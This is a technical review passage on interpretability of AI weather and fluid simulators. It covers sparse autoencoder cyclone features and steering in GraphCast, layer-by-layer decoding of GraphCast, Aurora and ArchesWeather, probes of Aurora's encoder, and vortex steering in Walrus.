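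Suppose a cyclone covers 40 nodes and a feature is active at 60, of which 24 are inside the cyclone. Precision is 24/60 = 0.4, recall is 24/40 = 0.6, and F1 is 0.48 out of a maximum of 1.

The best cyclone feature, number 3243, also scored 0.48, compared with 0.01 for the best neuron. The feature was active in every major cyclone region and followed individual storms such as Hurricane Ida in 2021 and Typhoon Hagibis in 2019.

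That gap probably exaggerates the SAE's advantage. The researchers trained the probes with cyclone nodes and other nodes weighted equally, which tends to make a probe produce many false alarms. If they counted every probability above one half as a detection, even an informative neuron would score badly. A neuron that responded at 90% of cyclone nodes and only 1% of the others would produce about 100 false alarms for every cyclone node, and its F1 would be below 0.02. An SAE feature has an advantage here because TopK sets it to exactly zero at most nodes. A probe that used all 512 entries of the hidden state would be a fairer comparison than any single neuron.

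For atmospheric rivers, which are long, narrow bands of very moist air, the best neuron scored 0.30, lower than all but one of the SAEs but still competitive. MacMillan and Ouellette suggest that atmospheric rivers are easier because they correlate strongly with the amount of water vapour in the air, which is an input to the model.

The third kind of event was blocking, in which an area of high pressure stays in place for days and diverts other weather around it. No feature in any of the SAEs scored above 0.1. This may be partly because a high counts as a block only if it persists, and GraphCast receives just two states six hours apart, which do not show how long the high has been there.

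The choice of method also affects whether storms show up. *Does Aurora Encode Atmospheric Structure?* (2026) applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which hidden states vary most, to a small version of the weather model Aurora. The leading directions captured the seasons but not storms. Aurora may still represent storms, because they are rare and local and so account for little of the total variation.

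### Making Hurricane Ida stronger or weaker

MacMillan and Ouellette scaled feature 3243, which is active in cyclones, while GraphCast was forecasting Hurricane Ida. They did this to test whether the feature affects the forecast, and whether it represents hurricanes or responds only to strong rotation in the air.

They first split the hidden state $v$ into the SAE's reconstruction $\hat v$ and the reconstruction error $v-\hat v$. They then multiplied the feature's activation $\alpha_f$ by $1+\gamma$, decoded the result and added the error back. If $d_f$ is the feature's direction, the new hidden state is

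$$v_{\text{mod}} = \bigl(\hat v + \gamma\,\alpha_f\,d_f\bigr) + (v-\hat v) = v + \gamma\,\alpha_f\,d_f.$$

The reconstruction error cancels out, so with $\gamma = 0$ the model makes exactly its ordinary forecast. This avoids the problem that made Mishra's ablations of Chronos hard to interpret. The formula also leaves a node unchanged wherever the feature is inactive, so the intervention can strengthen or weaken a storm but can't create one in calm air.

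The forecast started at 12:00 UTC on 28 August 2021, as Ida began to intensify rapidly, and ran for 40 steps. The researchers applied the change at layer 8 in every step, with $\gamma$ set to −0.5, −0.1, −0.05, 0, 0.05, 0.1 or 0.5. Higher values gave stronger maximum winds and lower central pressure. At every setting except the highest, the storm kept roughly the same path and died out over land. At $\gamma = 0.5$, it grew without limit into a physically impossible hurricane. MacMillan and Ouellette report similar responses in all the other cyclones they tested, but give no figures for them.

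The runaway growth can be understood as a feedback loop. A stronger storm in one step activates the feature more in the next, and the intervention then scales that larger activation again. If the whole increase carried over each time, eight steps (two days) would multiply the activation by $1.05^8 \approx 1.5$ at $\gamma = 0.05$, by 2.1 at $\gamma = 0.1$, and by about 26 at $\gamma = 0.5$. In practice only part of the increase carries over, but a value of $\gamma$ that looks moderate for one step can still be extreme over a rollout.

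### Three laws for a steered storm

A real hurricane can't have any combination of wind and pressure, so MacMillan and Ouellette ran three physical consistency checks on the altered forecasts.

1. Hydrostatic balance: the pressure difference between two heights has to support the weight of the air between them. In the forecast, this links the temperature of each layer of air to its thickness.
2. Mass conservation: air that flows together near the surface has to go somewhere, so it must rise.
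3. Gradient wind balance: around the eye of a cyclone, the inward push from the pressure difference has to match the outward forces on the circling air.

The third check is the most specific to hurricanes. With $Z$ for the height of a surface of constant pressure, $r$ for the distance from the eye, $v_\theta$ for the speed of the circling wind, $g$ for gravity and $f$ for the effect of the Earth's rotation,

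$$g\,\frac{\partial Z}{\partial r} = \frac{v_\theta^2}{r} + f v_\theta.$$

For a wind of 40 metres per second at 100 km from the eye, at about Ida's latitude, the right-hand side is 0.016 + 0.0028, so the pressure surface must slope by 1.9 metres per kilometre. If steering raises the wind to 48 metres per second, the slope must be 2.7 metres per kilometre. A wind 20% faster requires a slope about 40% steeper, so an intervention that enlarged every number by the same percentage would fail the check.

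The altered forecasts largely passed the first two checks. For moderate values of $\gamma$, the winds also closely matched those calculated from the pressure. None of the checks requires exact agreement. ERA5 itself departs slightly from hydrostatic balance, and the strong vertical motion in a hurricane is a reason to expect departures there.

The forecasts stayed in balance after the intervention on feature 3243, but MacMillan and Ouellette say that this may measure the model's ability to repair itself rather than show that the feature contains a physically correct concept of a hurricane. Eight more layers follow the intervention, and the altered weather then passes through the whole network again at every later step. All of these layers were trained to produce realistic weather, so they may turn a crude disturbance into a consistent storm, whatever the feature represents. Pushing the hidden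 states the same distance in random directions and repeating the checks would help to separate the two explanations. If those forecasts also stayed in balance, the later layers would be the cause.

### Which features strengthen a storm

Gu and Last ran a broader set of interventions, with control features, on seven cyclones that intensified rapidly. They scaled two features from the same SAE but did not change feature 3243. One, which they call the convection feature, is most active where air rises strongly, as it does in deep storm clouds. The other, which they call the vorticity feature, is most active where air near the surface rotates. At every step they changed only the part of the activation above its normal level for that place and season, and only within 1,500 km of the storm's starting position.

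Removing this excess reduced the predicted fall in the storm's central pressure by a median of 2.5 hPa for convection and 3.0 hPa for vorticity. The median was below 0.1 hPa for control features that were active about as often worldwide, but inside the storms those controls had only about 2% of the activity of the convection features, so there was little to remove. The controls therefore show that removing an arbitrary feature does not have the same effect, but removing any feature that is active in a storm still might. Gu and Last also ran a stricter control, with random directions of equal size, but only for a group of three convection features, and they left those results out of the main comparison.

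In a forecast of Hurricane Ida, doubling the activity of groups of convection and vorticity features raised the activity of feature 3243 by up to 65%. This weakens the case that feature 3243 alone represents hurricanes in GraphCast. Several features can strengthen the storm, and they affect one another through the forecast.

GraphCast tends to underestimate rapid intensification, so Gu and Last tried to correct its forecasts by amplifying the features. The table shows the error in central pressure, in hPa, for five of the storms when Gu and Last multiplied the convection feature by different factors. A factor of 1 is the unmodified forecast.

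| Storm | Factor 1 | Factor 1.5 | Factor 2 | Factor 2.5 | Factor 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ida | 8.87 | 7.43 | 5.25 | 2.59 | 4.06 |
| Michael | 6.40 | 5.72 | 4.67 | 3.36 | 1.62 |
| Haishen | 4.87 | 2.37 | 7.02 | 12.88 | 16.10 |
| Haiyan | 1.81 | 1.67 | 4.51 | 7.54 | 9.58 |
| Patricia | 6.56 | 6.53 | 6.50 | 6.44 | 6.51 |

With the best factor for each storm, the convection feature reduced the error by a median of 51% across the seven storms. But a forecaster can't know the best factor until the storm is over. When Gu and Last chose each storm's factor using the other six, the median error was 7.43 hPa, worse than the 6.40 hPa of the unmodified forecasts. The same procedure gave 2.54 hPa for the vorticity feature. Adding the average error of the other six storms to the predicted pressure gave 2.28 hPa.

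The simple correction changes only the reported pressure, whereas scaling a feature changes the whole predicted storm, including its winds. Both comparisons used ERA5 as the truth, but ERA5's central pressures for these storms are more than 40 hPa too high because its grid is too coarse to resolve the eye. A forecast can therefore agree closely with ERA5 and still badly underestimate the real storm's strength.

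Other groups have also used hidden states to correct storm forecasts. Bommer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding the Forecast*, report that steering Aurora reduced its underestimate of cyclone winds without spoiling its predictions of their paths. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Target Concept Tuning Improves Extreme Weather Forecasting*, used an SAE to decide when to correct the forecast. Using a set of extreme-weather cases, they searched Alibaba's weather model Baguan for the features whose adjustment would most reduce the forecast error. They then trained additional weights that take effect only where one of those features is active. For typhoons three days ahead, the error in sea-level pressure fell by 9.3% and the error in surface wind by 4.8%, with little change in the other variables. For this use, the features only have to be active in the situations where the model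 goes wrong, so they don't need a correct physical name.

### Five training runs, five different features

MacMillan and Ouellette trained each SAE only once. In *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained five SAEs with different random seeds on each of GraphCast's 16 layers. They used the same settings, with 4,096 features and 32 active, and compared the features with 205 cyclones from 2018 and 2019.

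The reference SAE for layer 8 had a feature much like 3243. Its median F1 for cyclone position was 0.512, compared with 0.203 for the next-best feature. Scores varied a lot over a storm's life. Early in Hurricane Dorian, the feature was weak and covered only part of the storm. F1 rose to 0.846 on 1 September 2019, when Dorian was near its peak, and fell again as the storm decayed. As an alarm, the feature would therefore be least useful early in a storm, when warnings are most valuable.

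The leading feature was different in each of the other training runs. Across the five SAEs, the leading feature's F1 ranged from 0.345 to 0.512, and its lead over the second-best feature ranged from 0.027 to 0.308. When the lead is as small as 0.027, no single feature stands out as the cyclone feature. In one of the SAEs, the feature that best located cyclones was not the one that best matched the low-pressure pattern around them.

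Liu and colleagues argue that a broader organisation recurs even though the individual features change. They measured how widely each property of a cyclone is spread over the features by

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2},$$

where $p_i$ is feature $i$'s share of the total score for that property. If four features have equal shares, $N_{\text{eff}}$ is 4, and if one has everything, it is 1. In the reference SAE it was about 18 for position, 60 for the pressure pattern and 703 for intensity. The overlap between position and pressure was concentrated in about four features. Liu and colleagues conclude that each property involves several features and that some features serve both position and pressure.

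The figure for intensity is not very informative, because a feature scored points if its activation was closer to the storm's strength than a constant value of zero was. On the scale used, a feature with the same moderate activation in every storm would also score points, even though it would not represent intensity.

The evidence that the organisation recurs is also fairly weak. To compare the training runs, Liu and colleagues took the four features that best located cyclones in each SAE, so $N_{\text{eff}}$ could only lie between 1 and 4. For position, it was between 3.1 and 3.9 in all five layer-8 SAEs, which is reasonably consistent. For the pressure pattern, it varied from 1.2 to 2.9, more than half of the possible range. Some overlap between position and pressure is inevitable, because a cyclone is an area of low pressure. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the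 structure of the storms from that of GraphCast's hidden states or the SAE. Gerasimov and colleagues found a similar mix of changing features and stable structure in a language model.

The clearest new result is that features in the deeper layers seem to mark where a storm is going to be. Liu and colleagues compared the activity of the leading feature in each layer with the storm's current position and its position six hours later. Up to layer 7, the feature matched the current position at least as well as the later one. From layer 8 onwards, it matched the later position better, and from layer 9 it also matched the later pressure pattern better. A storm moving at 20 km per hour covers 120 km in six hours, about the length of one short link in the mesh. In *Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding*, Beylich, Tempest and colleagues (2026) found a similar gradual change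 when they turned GraphCast's intermediate hidden states back into weather maps.

This affects how researchers should score such features, because a feature that perfectly marked the storm's next position would score lower against a map of its present one. Liu and colleagues did not intervene on any feature, and they say their results show that the features correspond to storms, not that GraphCast uses them.

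### Features with curved responses

Every SAE so far computes a feature's activation from a weighted sum of the hidden state. Cheon (2026), in *Beyond Linear Superposition*, argues that this suits the atmosphere badly, because many weather patterns appear only above a threshold or stop growing once they have fully formed. Cheon's KAN-SAE passes each weighted sum through a curve of its own:

$$z_j = \phi_j\bigl([W_{\text{enc}}(x-b_{\text{pre}})+b_{\text{enc}}]_j\bigr).$$

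An ordinary SAE of this type applies the same function to every feature, setting negative sums to zero and leaving positive ones unchanged. KAN-SAE instead learns a separate function $\phi_j$ for each feature, each with nine adjustable parameters. The name refers to Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, which use learned curves of this kind throughout. The decoder is unchanged, so KAN-SAE still rebuilds the hidden state as a sum of fixed directions.

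Cheon tested KAN-SAE on SONNY, a weather transformer with 20.5 million weights and a much coarser grid than GraphCast's. KAN-SAE used 975 of its 1,024 features, while an ordinary SAE with the same number of features used 566. KAN-SAE's features also overlapped less, but its reconstruction was slightly worse, explaining 84.2% of the variance compared with 86.6% for the ordinary SAE.

For the European heatwave of June 2019, one KAN-SAE feature peaked within 2 degrees of the centre, while the best match in the ordinary SAE peaked 51 degrees away, over the Middle East. For Typhoon Mangkhut in 2018, both kinds of SAE had a feature within 3 degrees of the storm. Features can apparently represent cyclones without curved responses, which agrees with the results on GraphCast.

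Cheon then added the heatwave feature's direction to SONNY's hidden states. At the highest strength, the 24-hour forecast became 1.42 °C warmer on average over Europe and more than 3 °C warmer in parts of France and Spain, with little change elsewhere. The abstract describes the typhoon feature as confirmed by steering too, but the steering experiments cover only the heatwave feature.

These results don't yet show that the curves are responsible. The ordinary SAE was a weak baseline because it lacked the extra training term that MacMillan and Ouellette used to revive unused features. Cheon also defined used features differently for the two models, counting a KAN-SAE feature if its curve was large enough and an ordinary SAE feature if it was ever active.

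The heatwave feature's curve stays near zero and then rises steeply. A curve that only rises can't move the peak on a map, because the place with the largest weighted sum still has the largest activation. The better location must therefore come from the weights that KAN-SAE happened to learn. Steering doesn't test the curve either, because it adds a fixed direction and bypasses the encoder. The forecast temperature rose almost exactly in proportion to the steering strength.

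The heatwave feature overlapped with a blocking high, a type of event for which MacMillan and Ouellette found no useful feature in GraphCast. Training KAN-SAE and a TopK SAE on the same GraphCast hidden states, with several seeds each, would show whether an SAE with curved responses can find a useful feature for blocking highs.

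## How weather forecasts form layer by layer

A method borrowed from work on language models can show what a weather model's forecast would be if the model stopped after a given layer. It turns the hidden state after each layer into an ordinary weather map, which a meteorologist can compare with the finished forecast. A sparse autoencoder doesn't show this, because it only splits the hidden state at one layer into features. Researchers have applied the method to three quite different weather models and found much the same pattern in each. However, the method includes a trained component, which may do some of the forecasting itself.

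### Reading a model before it has finished

In most large networks, each layer adds something to the hidden state instead of replacing it. If $h_i$ is the hidden state after $i$ layers and $F_i$ is what the next layer computes,

$$h_{i+1} = h_i + F_i(h_i).$$

A language model's output head turns the last hidden state into scores, called logits, for every possible next word. The logit lens, a method from 2020, applies the same head to an earlier hidden state, skipping the remaining layers. In GPT-2, the resulting predictions move fairly steadily towards the final one from layer to layer.

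The logit lens fails on many other models. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) reports that for two of them, the top guess was often just the input word in more than half the layers. One reason is that the layers the lens skips add something that isn't zero on average. Another is that a network can store the same information along different directions at different depths.

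The two-entry model from the opening section, with the output $y = 3a - b + 2$, shows both problems. Its final state (3, 4) gives 7. If a middle layer holds $b$ first and $a$ second, and $a$ is still 1 too low, the state is (4, 2), and applying the output head directly gives 12. Swapping the entries and adding 1 to the first restores (3, 4) and the correct output.

The tuned lens learns a correction of this kind. For each layer, Belrose and colleagues trained a matrix $A_i$ and a constant $b_i$, and applied the output head to $A_ih_i + b_i$. They trained these to match the model's final output instead of the true next word, so training doesn't reward the correction for learning facts about language that the model hasn't learned. To test the lens, they erased directions it used at layer 18 of a small language model. The directions with the largest effect on the lens's output also tended to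 have the largest effect on the model's output (rank correlation 0.89).

### From hidden states to weather maps

In *Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding*, Beylich and colleagues replaced the language model's output head with a weather model's decoder:

$$\hat X_i = \mathrm{dec}(W_i h_i + b_i).$$

Here $\hat X_i$ is the weather map after $i$ layers. The matrix $W_i$ and constant $b_i$ form a "translator", which is the same everywhere on the globe and so can't move information from one place to another. The researchers trained the translators on forecasts from 2020, minimising the squared difference between the translated state and the model's own final hidden state. Without translators, the maps contained traces of the mesh or other internal structure and, especially in early layers, impossibly large values.

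They applied the method to GraphCast, Aurora and ArchesWeather. *A Foundation Model for the Earth System* (Bodnar, Bruinsma and colleagues, 2024) describes Aurora, a Microsoft model pretrained on more than a million hours of weather and climate data. Its encoder cuts each map into patches and compresses the levels of the atmosphere into three learned levels, plus one for the surface. In each of the 48 transformer layers that follow, attention covers only a small window of neighbouring patches, and the windows shift between layers so information can spread. Aurora halves its internal resolution after layers 6 and 16 and restores it after layers 32 and 42. Skip connections carry fine detail directly from layer 6 to the last stage.

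Couairon, Lessig and colleagues (2024) designed ArchesWeather to need little compute for training. It combines attention within horizontal windows with attention across the whole vertical column of air, whereas the earlier model Pangu-Weather let only neighbouring levels interact within a network layer. The change cut the error in one-day forecasts of 500 hPa height, the standard measure used in the last section, by 6%. The version that Beylich and colleagues studied took about 5 GPU-days to train, compared with 600 for Aurora.

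Aurora and ArchesWeather change resolution as data passes through them, so the researchers kept each model's own resolution changes and skip connections and chained up to three translators. A map decoded from layer 20 of Aurora therefore also contains fine detail from layer 6.

| | GraphCast | Aurora | ArchesWeather |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 36.7 million | 1.3 billion | 89 million |
| Layers between encoder and decoder | 16 | 48 | 32 |
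| Grid spacing | 0.25° | 0.25° | 1.5° |
| Forecast step | 6 hours | 6 hours | 24 hours |
| Squared error before the first layer, relative to a forecast of no change (most variables) | 30–70% | 50–85% | 60–80% |
| Correlation of the early and final predicted change, 500 hPa height | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Correlation of the early and final predicted change, air temperature at 2 m | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
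| Average wavenumber of the first and last adjustments, 500 hPa height | 13 → 71 | 27 → 107 | 12 → 25 |
| Average wavenumber of the first and last adjustments, west–east wind at 10 m | 50 → 69 | 72 → 357 | 18 → 37 |

### A forecast before the first layer

Across 48 test forecasts, the decoded maps improved with every layer except the last one in Aurora's first stage, which made them slightly worse. The gains were largest at the start of each stage and then shrank. Air pressure was already fairly accurate in the early maps, while humidity improved most towards the end.

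The maps were useful even before the first layer had run. The nodes of GraphCast's mesh had not yet exchanged information, but the decoded map already showed the large waves of the mid-latitudes shifted downstream. This initial step reduced the error more than any single layer did. Beylich and colleagues conclude that the encoder and decoder do part of the forecasting. They suggest that two successive weather states, the differences between neighbouring points, and the time and place are enough to predict regular patterns. GraphCast's good early temperature map may come from its data on incoming sunlight, which the other two models don't receive.

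Another explanation is that the translator may do some of the forecasting itself. The translator used before the first layer is a linear map trained to turn the encoded input into the hidden state of the finished forecast. Suppose the encoder stores only the current pressure, 1,005 hPa, and the pressure six hours ago, 1,008 hPa. The weighted sum 2 × 1,005 − 1,008 = 1,002 continues the trend, and the translator could learn those weights even if the encoder did no forecasting. Each of GraphCast's translators has 512 × 512 + 512 = 262,656 adjustable numbers, enough for many such sums.

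Training the translator to match the model's own final state doesn't remove this problem. That target contains no information about the weather beyond what the whole model has, but training still favors a translator that does the work of later layers wherever a linear map can.

Beylich and colleagues checked whether the translators mainly correct for changes in how the models store information. They measured how the entries of the hidden state vary together at each depth. After translation, these patterns were much more alike across the layers of GraphCast and Aurora, but less so in ArchesWeather. They caution that a few highly variable directions can dominate this measure. They did not repeat the interventions that Belrose and colleagues used.

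Memorisation is a smaller concern, even though the test dates came from the same year as the training data, because GraphCast's translators were trained on about 48 million hidden states (1,170 global states with 40,962 nodes each). A more useful control would train a translator on the output of an encoder with random weights. If that translator's maps were equally good, the early forecast would not be evidence that GraphCast's encoder had learned anything.

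The improvement from layer to layer is more convincing. GraphCast's translators are all the same size, so if the best linear map performs better after layer 5 than after layer 4, layer 5 has added something that a linear map at each location could not.

### Large patterns before small ones

Subtracting each decoded map from the next shows what each layer changed. The researchers measured the scale of these changes by their average wavenumber,

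$$\bar\ell = \frac{\sum_\ell \ell\,P(\ell)}{\sum_\ell P(\ell)},$$

where $P(\ell)$ is the strength of the pattern at wavenumber $\ell$. A wavenumber of $\ell$ corresponds to highs and lows roughly $20{,}000/\ell$ km across. For 500 hPa height in GraphCast, the average rose from 13 to 71, or from about 1,500 km to 280 km. The changes also got smaller. In one example, the largest fell from about 31 metres in the first layers to 4 metres in the late ones.

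Aurora and ArchesWeather follow the same order overall, from large patterns to small, though Aurora returns to larger patterns at its coarsest resolution. Beylich and colleagues find this order intuitive because most of the atmosphere's variation is at large scales, so correcting those first reduces the error fastest.

The translators could exaggerate this effect. A translator trained on squared error predicts an average where it is uncertain, which blurs small details, so maps decoded from early layers would tend to look smooth in any case. But Craig, Selz and colleagues (2026) also found in *The physics of AI weather models* that GraphCast and Aurora change large scales first. Slides from the same group show the same order in the hidden states of three versions of GraphCast without decoding them, so the translators can't be the whole explanation.

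Craig and colleagues also propose that weather models may share an underlying description of the atmosphere. They treat the hidden state at each mesh point as the position of a particle, which the layers move towards the minimum of a learned "free energy". Large steps at first and small ones later would fit this idea, but also the simpler explanation that large errors are worth correcting first.

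The slides include a preliminary test of whether GraphCast and Aurora treat the same situations as similar. The overlap between their nearest neighbours was about 0.5 in the wintry mid-latitudes and 0.8 in the tropics, compared with about 0.95 between versions of GraphCast. Similar weather should produce similar hidden states in any reasonable model, so some overlap is inevitable. A comparison with untrained models would show how much of the overlap comes from training.

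### Small patterns come into balance late

Away from the equator, large-scale winds are close to geostrophic balance, in which the push from high to low pressure balances the effect of the Earth's rotation. This is the gradient wind balance from the last section without the term for curved flow. Beylich and colleagues measured the difference between the actual wind and the balanced wind as a fraction of the balanced wind. If the pressure pattern implies a balanced wind of 20 metres per second and the actual wind is 23 metres per second in the same direction, the fraction is 0.15.

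For patterns larger than about 1,000 km, the ratio was 0.2 or less from the earliest layers of GraphCast and Aurora. In ArchesWeather, it started at 0.3 and reached 0.2 only in the final stage. For smaller patterns, the ratio fell by about 30% across the models' layers and ended close to its value in ERA5. A second ratio, which compares the spreading of the air with its rotation, also fell by about 30% but ended below its ERA5 value.

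This makes it more plausible that later layers, rather than the steered feature, kept wind and pressure consistent in the altered GraphCast hurricanes from the last section. Testing this directly would require decoding the steered forecast at each layer after the intervention.

### What linear probes find in Aurora

Richards and Balan (2025), in *Physical Consistency of Aurora's Encoder*, trained linear classifiers on the output of Aurora's encoder to recognise land, extreme heat in Europe and unstable air. They defined instability by the K-index,

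$$K = (T_{850}-T_{500}) + D_{850} - (T_{700}-D_{700}),$$

where $T$ is the temperature and $D$ the dew point in °C at the given pressure in hPa. Warm, moist air below cold air gives a high value and makes thunderstorms more likely. With temperatures of 18, 8 and −10 °C at the three levels from the bottom up, and dew points of 14 and 4 °C at the lower two, $K$ is 28 + 14 − 4 = 38.

| Target | Precision | Recall |
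|---|---|---|
| Land or sea | 99.7% | 99.8% |
| Heat above the 75th percentile | 96.3% | 95.1% |
| Heat above the 90th percentile | 93.5% | 91.5% |
| Heat above the 95th percentile | 89.8% | 88.4% |
| Heat above the 99th percentile | 89.2% | 79.5% |
| K-index threshold of 20 | 98.3% | 98.2% |
| K-index threshold of 35 | 93.6% | 92.1% |

The high scores are less impressive than they look. Bodnar and colleagues explain that Aurora's inputs include a map of land and sea. The inputs also include the temperatures that define extreme heat, and the temperature and humidity that determine the K-index. The classifiers show that the encoder preserves this information in an accessible form, which an encoder with random weights might also do.

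The classifier may be responsible for the lower recall for rare events, which Richards and Balan interpret as a limitation of Aurora. The published scores imply that only about 3% of cases were above the 99th percentile for heat. A standard classifier reports an event when its estimated probability exceeds one half, and with so few positive examples it tends to miss borderline cases. A lower threshold would catch more of them but also produce more false alarms. The data also covered only ten time steps from two and a half days in July 2024, so they are weak evidence about heatwaves in general.

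### Why a missing storm cluster proves little

*Does Aurora Encode Atmospheric Structure?*, by Kasteleyn and Lucic, examined hidden states from the middle of Aurora's network over the United States in 2005. The study used the small version of Aurora, which *Xaurora* (2026) lists as the least accurate of the three public versions. For each day, Kasteleyn and Lucic summarised every entry of the hidden state by its mean and two measures of its size and spread over the region. They then applied principal component analysis to these summaries.

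The leading direction accounted for 24.1% of the variance and separated summer from winter. This is expected, because the weather changes with the seasons and Aurora receives the date as an input. The 17 stormy days did not form a separate cluster from the 30 calm ones. The two groups differed along the line joining their averages, but they overlapped.

Because storms are rare, this kind of analysis can miss them. Suppose one entry of the hidden state is 10 in summer and −10 in winter, and another is 1 on the year's 17 stormy days and 0 on the rest. The first has more than 2,000 times the variance of the second, even though the second identifies every storm perfectly. Averaging over a region makes storms even harder to find. If a storm changes the hidden state over 2% of the area, the regional mean moves by only 2% of the local change.

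The hidden states may also contain the information in a form that no straight line can separate. Suppose four storms have the hidden states (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), perhaps because their winds blow in different directions, and calm days are at (0, 0). The average of the storms' hidden states is the same as a calm day's, and no straight line separates all the storms from the calm days, but distance from the centre distinguishes them without error. Cheon's heatwave feature in the weather model SONNY shows that one search can miss what another finds in the same hidden states.

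With only 47 days, even a successful linear separation would have meant little. Each summary contains far more than 47 numbers, and in that many dimensions a linear boundary can almost always separate 47 points, however they are labeled. A fair test would need many more storms and would score the classifier on storms it had not seen. It would also need a better definition of a storm, since Kasteleyn and Lucic used only the highest wind speed in the region. They acknowledge this, the small sample and the limits of linear methods. Bommer and colleagues steered Aurora's hidden states to correct its cyclone winds, which is separate evidence that those states contain usable information about storms.

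Kasteleyn and Lucic also traced which inputs contributed to Aurora's hidden states over Europe during the Great Storm of 1987. Their method, layer-wise relevance propagation, works backwards and divides each entry's relevance among the entries that produced it:

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{\varepsilon + \sum_m a_m w_{mk}}\,R_k.$$

Here $a_jw_{jk}$ is the contribution of entry $j$ to entry $k$ in the next layer, and $\varepsilon$ prevents division by numbers close to zero. If two entries contribute 3 and 1 to an entry with relevance 8, they receive relevances of about 6 and 2. For the 1987 storm, the most relevant inputs lay around the cyclone and its fronts. On an ordinary day in January 2020, the most relevant inputs followed fixed features such as the terrain of Scandinavia.

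Masking the most relevant 1% of points over the North Atlantic and Europe changed the pressure forecast 3.31 times as much, in squared error, as masking a random 1%. If the errors are in pascals, as in ERA5, the typical change was about 2.3 hPa for the relevant points and 1.3 hPa for the random ones. The test covered one storm, and random points mostly fall outside it. Comparing against the 1% of points with the strongest winds would be a stricter test, because a plain weather map already shows where those are.

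## Physical concepts in the fluid simulator Walrus

Walrus, which the research group Polymathic AI released in 2025, uses the same weights to simulate liquids, plasmas, sound waves and gas in space. GraphCast and Aurora simulate only the Earth's atmosphere. If Walrus has a general concept of a vortex, one direction in its hidden states should affect rotation in several of the systems it simulates. One study found directions that seem to do this. Another searched for features that consistently follow a standard measure of rotation, and found none that kept the same role for long. The two results are compatible. Neither study tested whether the simulated flows obey the equations of fluid motion.

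### The model and its test flow

Walrus is a transformer with 1.3 billion parameters and 40 blocks. Its encoder compresses a two-dimensional field into 32 × 32 positions. Each block has one attention layer across time steps and another across positions. The model predicts the change to the next state from several past states, and it makes longer forecasts by rollout, feeding its predicted states back in as input.

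Walrus's training data cover 19 physical scenarios, most of them from *The Well* (Ohana, McCabe and colleagues, 2024), a public collection of 15 terabytes of simulations. Its 16 datasets range from bacteria-like active particles to merging neutron stars.

Both studies concentrate on shear flow, in which neighbouring layers of fluid slide past each other. The simulations also include a dye that drifts with the fluid. With $u$ for velocity, $p$ for pressure and $s$ for the concentration of dye, the equations are

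$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t}+u\cdot\nabla u=-\nabla p+\nu\nabla^2u,\qquad \frac{\partial s}{\partial t}+u\cdot\nabla s=D\nabla^2s,\qquad \nabla\cdot u=0.$$

Here $\nu$ is the viscosity and $D$ measures how fast the dye spreads by itself. The Reynolds number is $1/\nu$ and the Schmidt number is $\nu/D$. The last equation means the fluid can't be compressed. The dye doesn't appear in the equation for velocity, so it makes the flow visible without affecting it. At high Reynolds numbers, small disturbances between the layers can grow into vortices.

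### Adding and removing vortices

Fear, McCabe and colleagues (2025), in *Physics Steering*, sorted shear flows into a group with vortices and a smooth, or laminar, group. They recorded Walrus's hidden states after the last block, normalised them, and averaged each group at every time and place $i$. The difference between the averages is the steering direction:

$$\Delta_i=\mu_i^{\text{vortex}}-\mu_i^{\text{laminar}},\qquad h'=h+\alpha\,\lVert h\rVert^2\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert^2}.$$

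They then rescaled $h'$ to the original length of $h$, and repeated this at every step of the rollout. For example, if $h=(4,3)$, $\Delta=(0,5)$ and $\alpha=0.4$, the sum is (4, 5), and rescaling it to length 5 gives (3.12, 3.90). The second entry has grown as intended, but the first has shrunk, so steering also weakens whatever else the hidden state contains. The push is $\alpha\lVert h\rVert/\lVert\Delta\rVert$ times as long as $h$, so the same $\alpha$ can give a small push for one concept and a large one for another.

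Subtracting the direction from a flow with two large vortices gradually removed the vortices and left the flow smooth and parallel. Adding it to a laminar flow produced slight rotation at an $\alpha$ of 0.1 to 0.4 and well-formed vortices at 0.4 to 0.5.

Fear and colleagues explain that creating a vortex is better evidence than removing one. Walrus predicts changes, and these simulations start out smooth, so an intervention that merely set many predicted changes to zero would leave the flow smooth. This would look like successful removal of a vortex, but the same intervention could not create one.

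But the vortices could have arisen even if Walrus had no concept of a vortex. The laminar flow in the main test had a Reynolds number of 500,000, at which shear flow is easily disturbed, so a push in a random direction might have set off vortices that Walrus then simulated in the ordinary way. Fear and colleagues do not report a comparison with random directions. They found that flows close to forming vortices needed only a small push, while others needed one so large that the pressure and velocity fields became distorted and unphysical.

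The direction may also contain something closer to a picture of an average vortex than to the concept of a vortex. $\Delta$ has a separate entry for every location, and only the decoder comes after the last block, so adding $\Delta$ could nearly amount to pasting that picture into the output. Subtracting $\Delta$ would then paste in the picture's negative. This is consistent with negative steering inverting the pressure field when it should have flattened it.

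Fear and colleagues also tested a version of $\Delta$ averaged over all places and times. Subtracting it gave a natural-looking laminar flow. Adding it at an $\alpha$ of 0.7 gave a smaller, less well-formed vortex than adding the full version at 0.2. The weaker result is more persuasive because a change that is the same everywhere can't determine where a vortex goes or what shape it has, so those details have to come from the flow and the rest of the model.

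The two groups probably differed in more than their vortices. At a Reynolds number of 10,000, the vortex group includes simulations with a Schmidt number of 0.1, and the laminar group includes simulations with a Schmidt number of 1. The dye has no effect on the flow, so the Schmidt number can't cause vortices. The simulations must therefore have differed in their starting conditions or in the time period the researchers used, and $\Delta$ would include any such difference.

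### Diffusion and speed

To find a diffusion direction, Fear and colleagues compared flows with the same Reynolds number in which the dye's diffusivity $D$ differed by a factor of 50. Adding the direction blurred the boundary between dyed and clear fluid, and subtracting it sharpened the boundary. Adding it also enlarged low-pressure areas and smoothed differences in velocity.

Under the equations, changing $D$ alone would alter the dye but leave velocity and pressure unchanged, so the steering direction must do more than change the dye's diffusivity. It may act like extra viscosity, or it may simply blur every field. This casts doubt on Fear and colleagues' view that the smoother gradients are an encouraging sign that steering changes all fields consistently.

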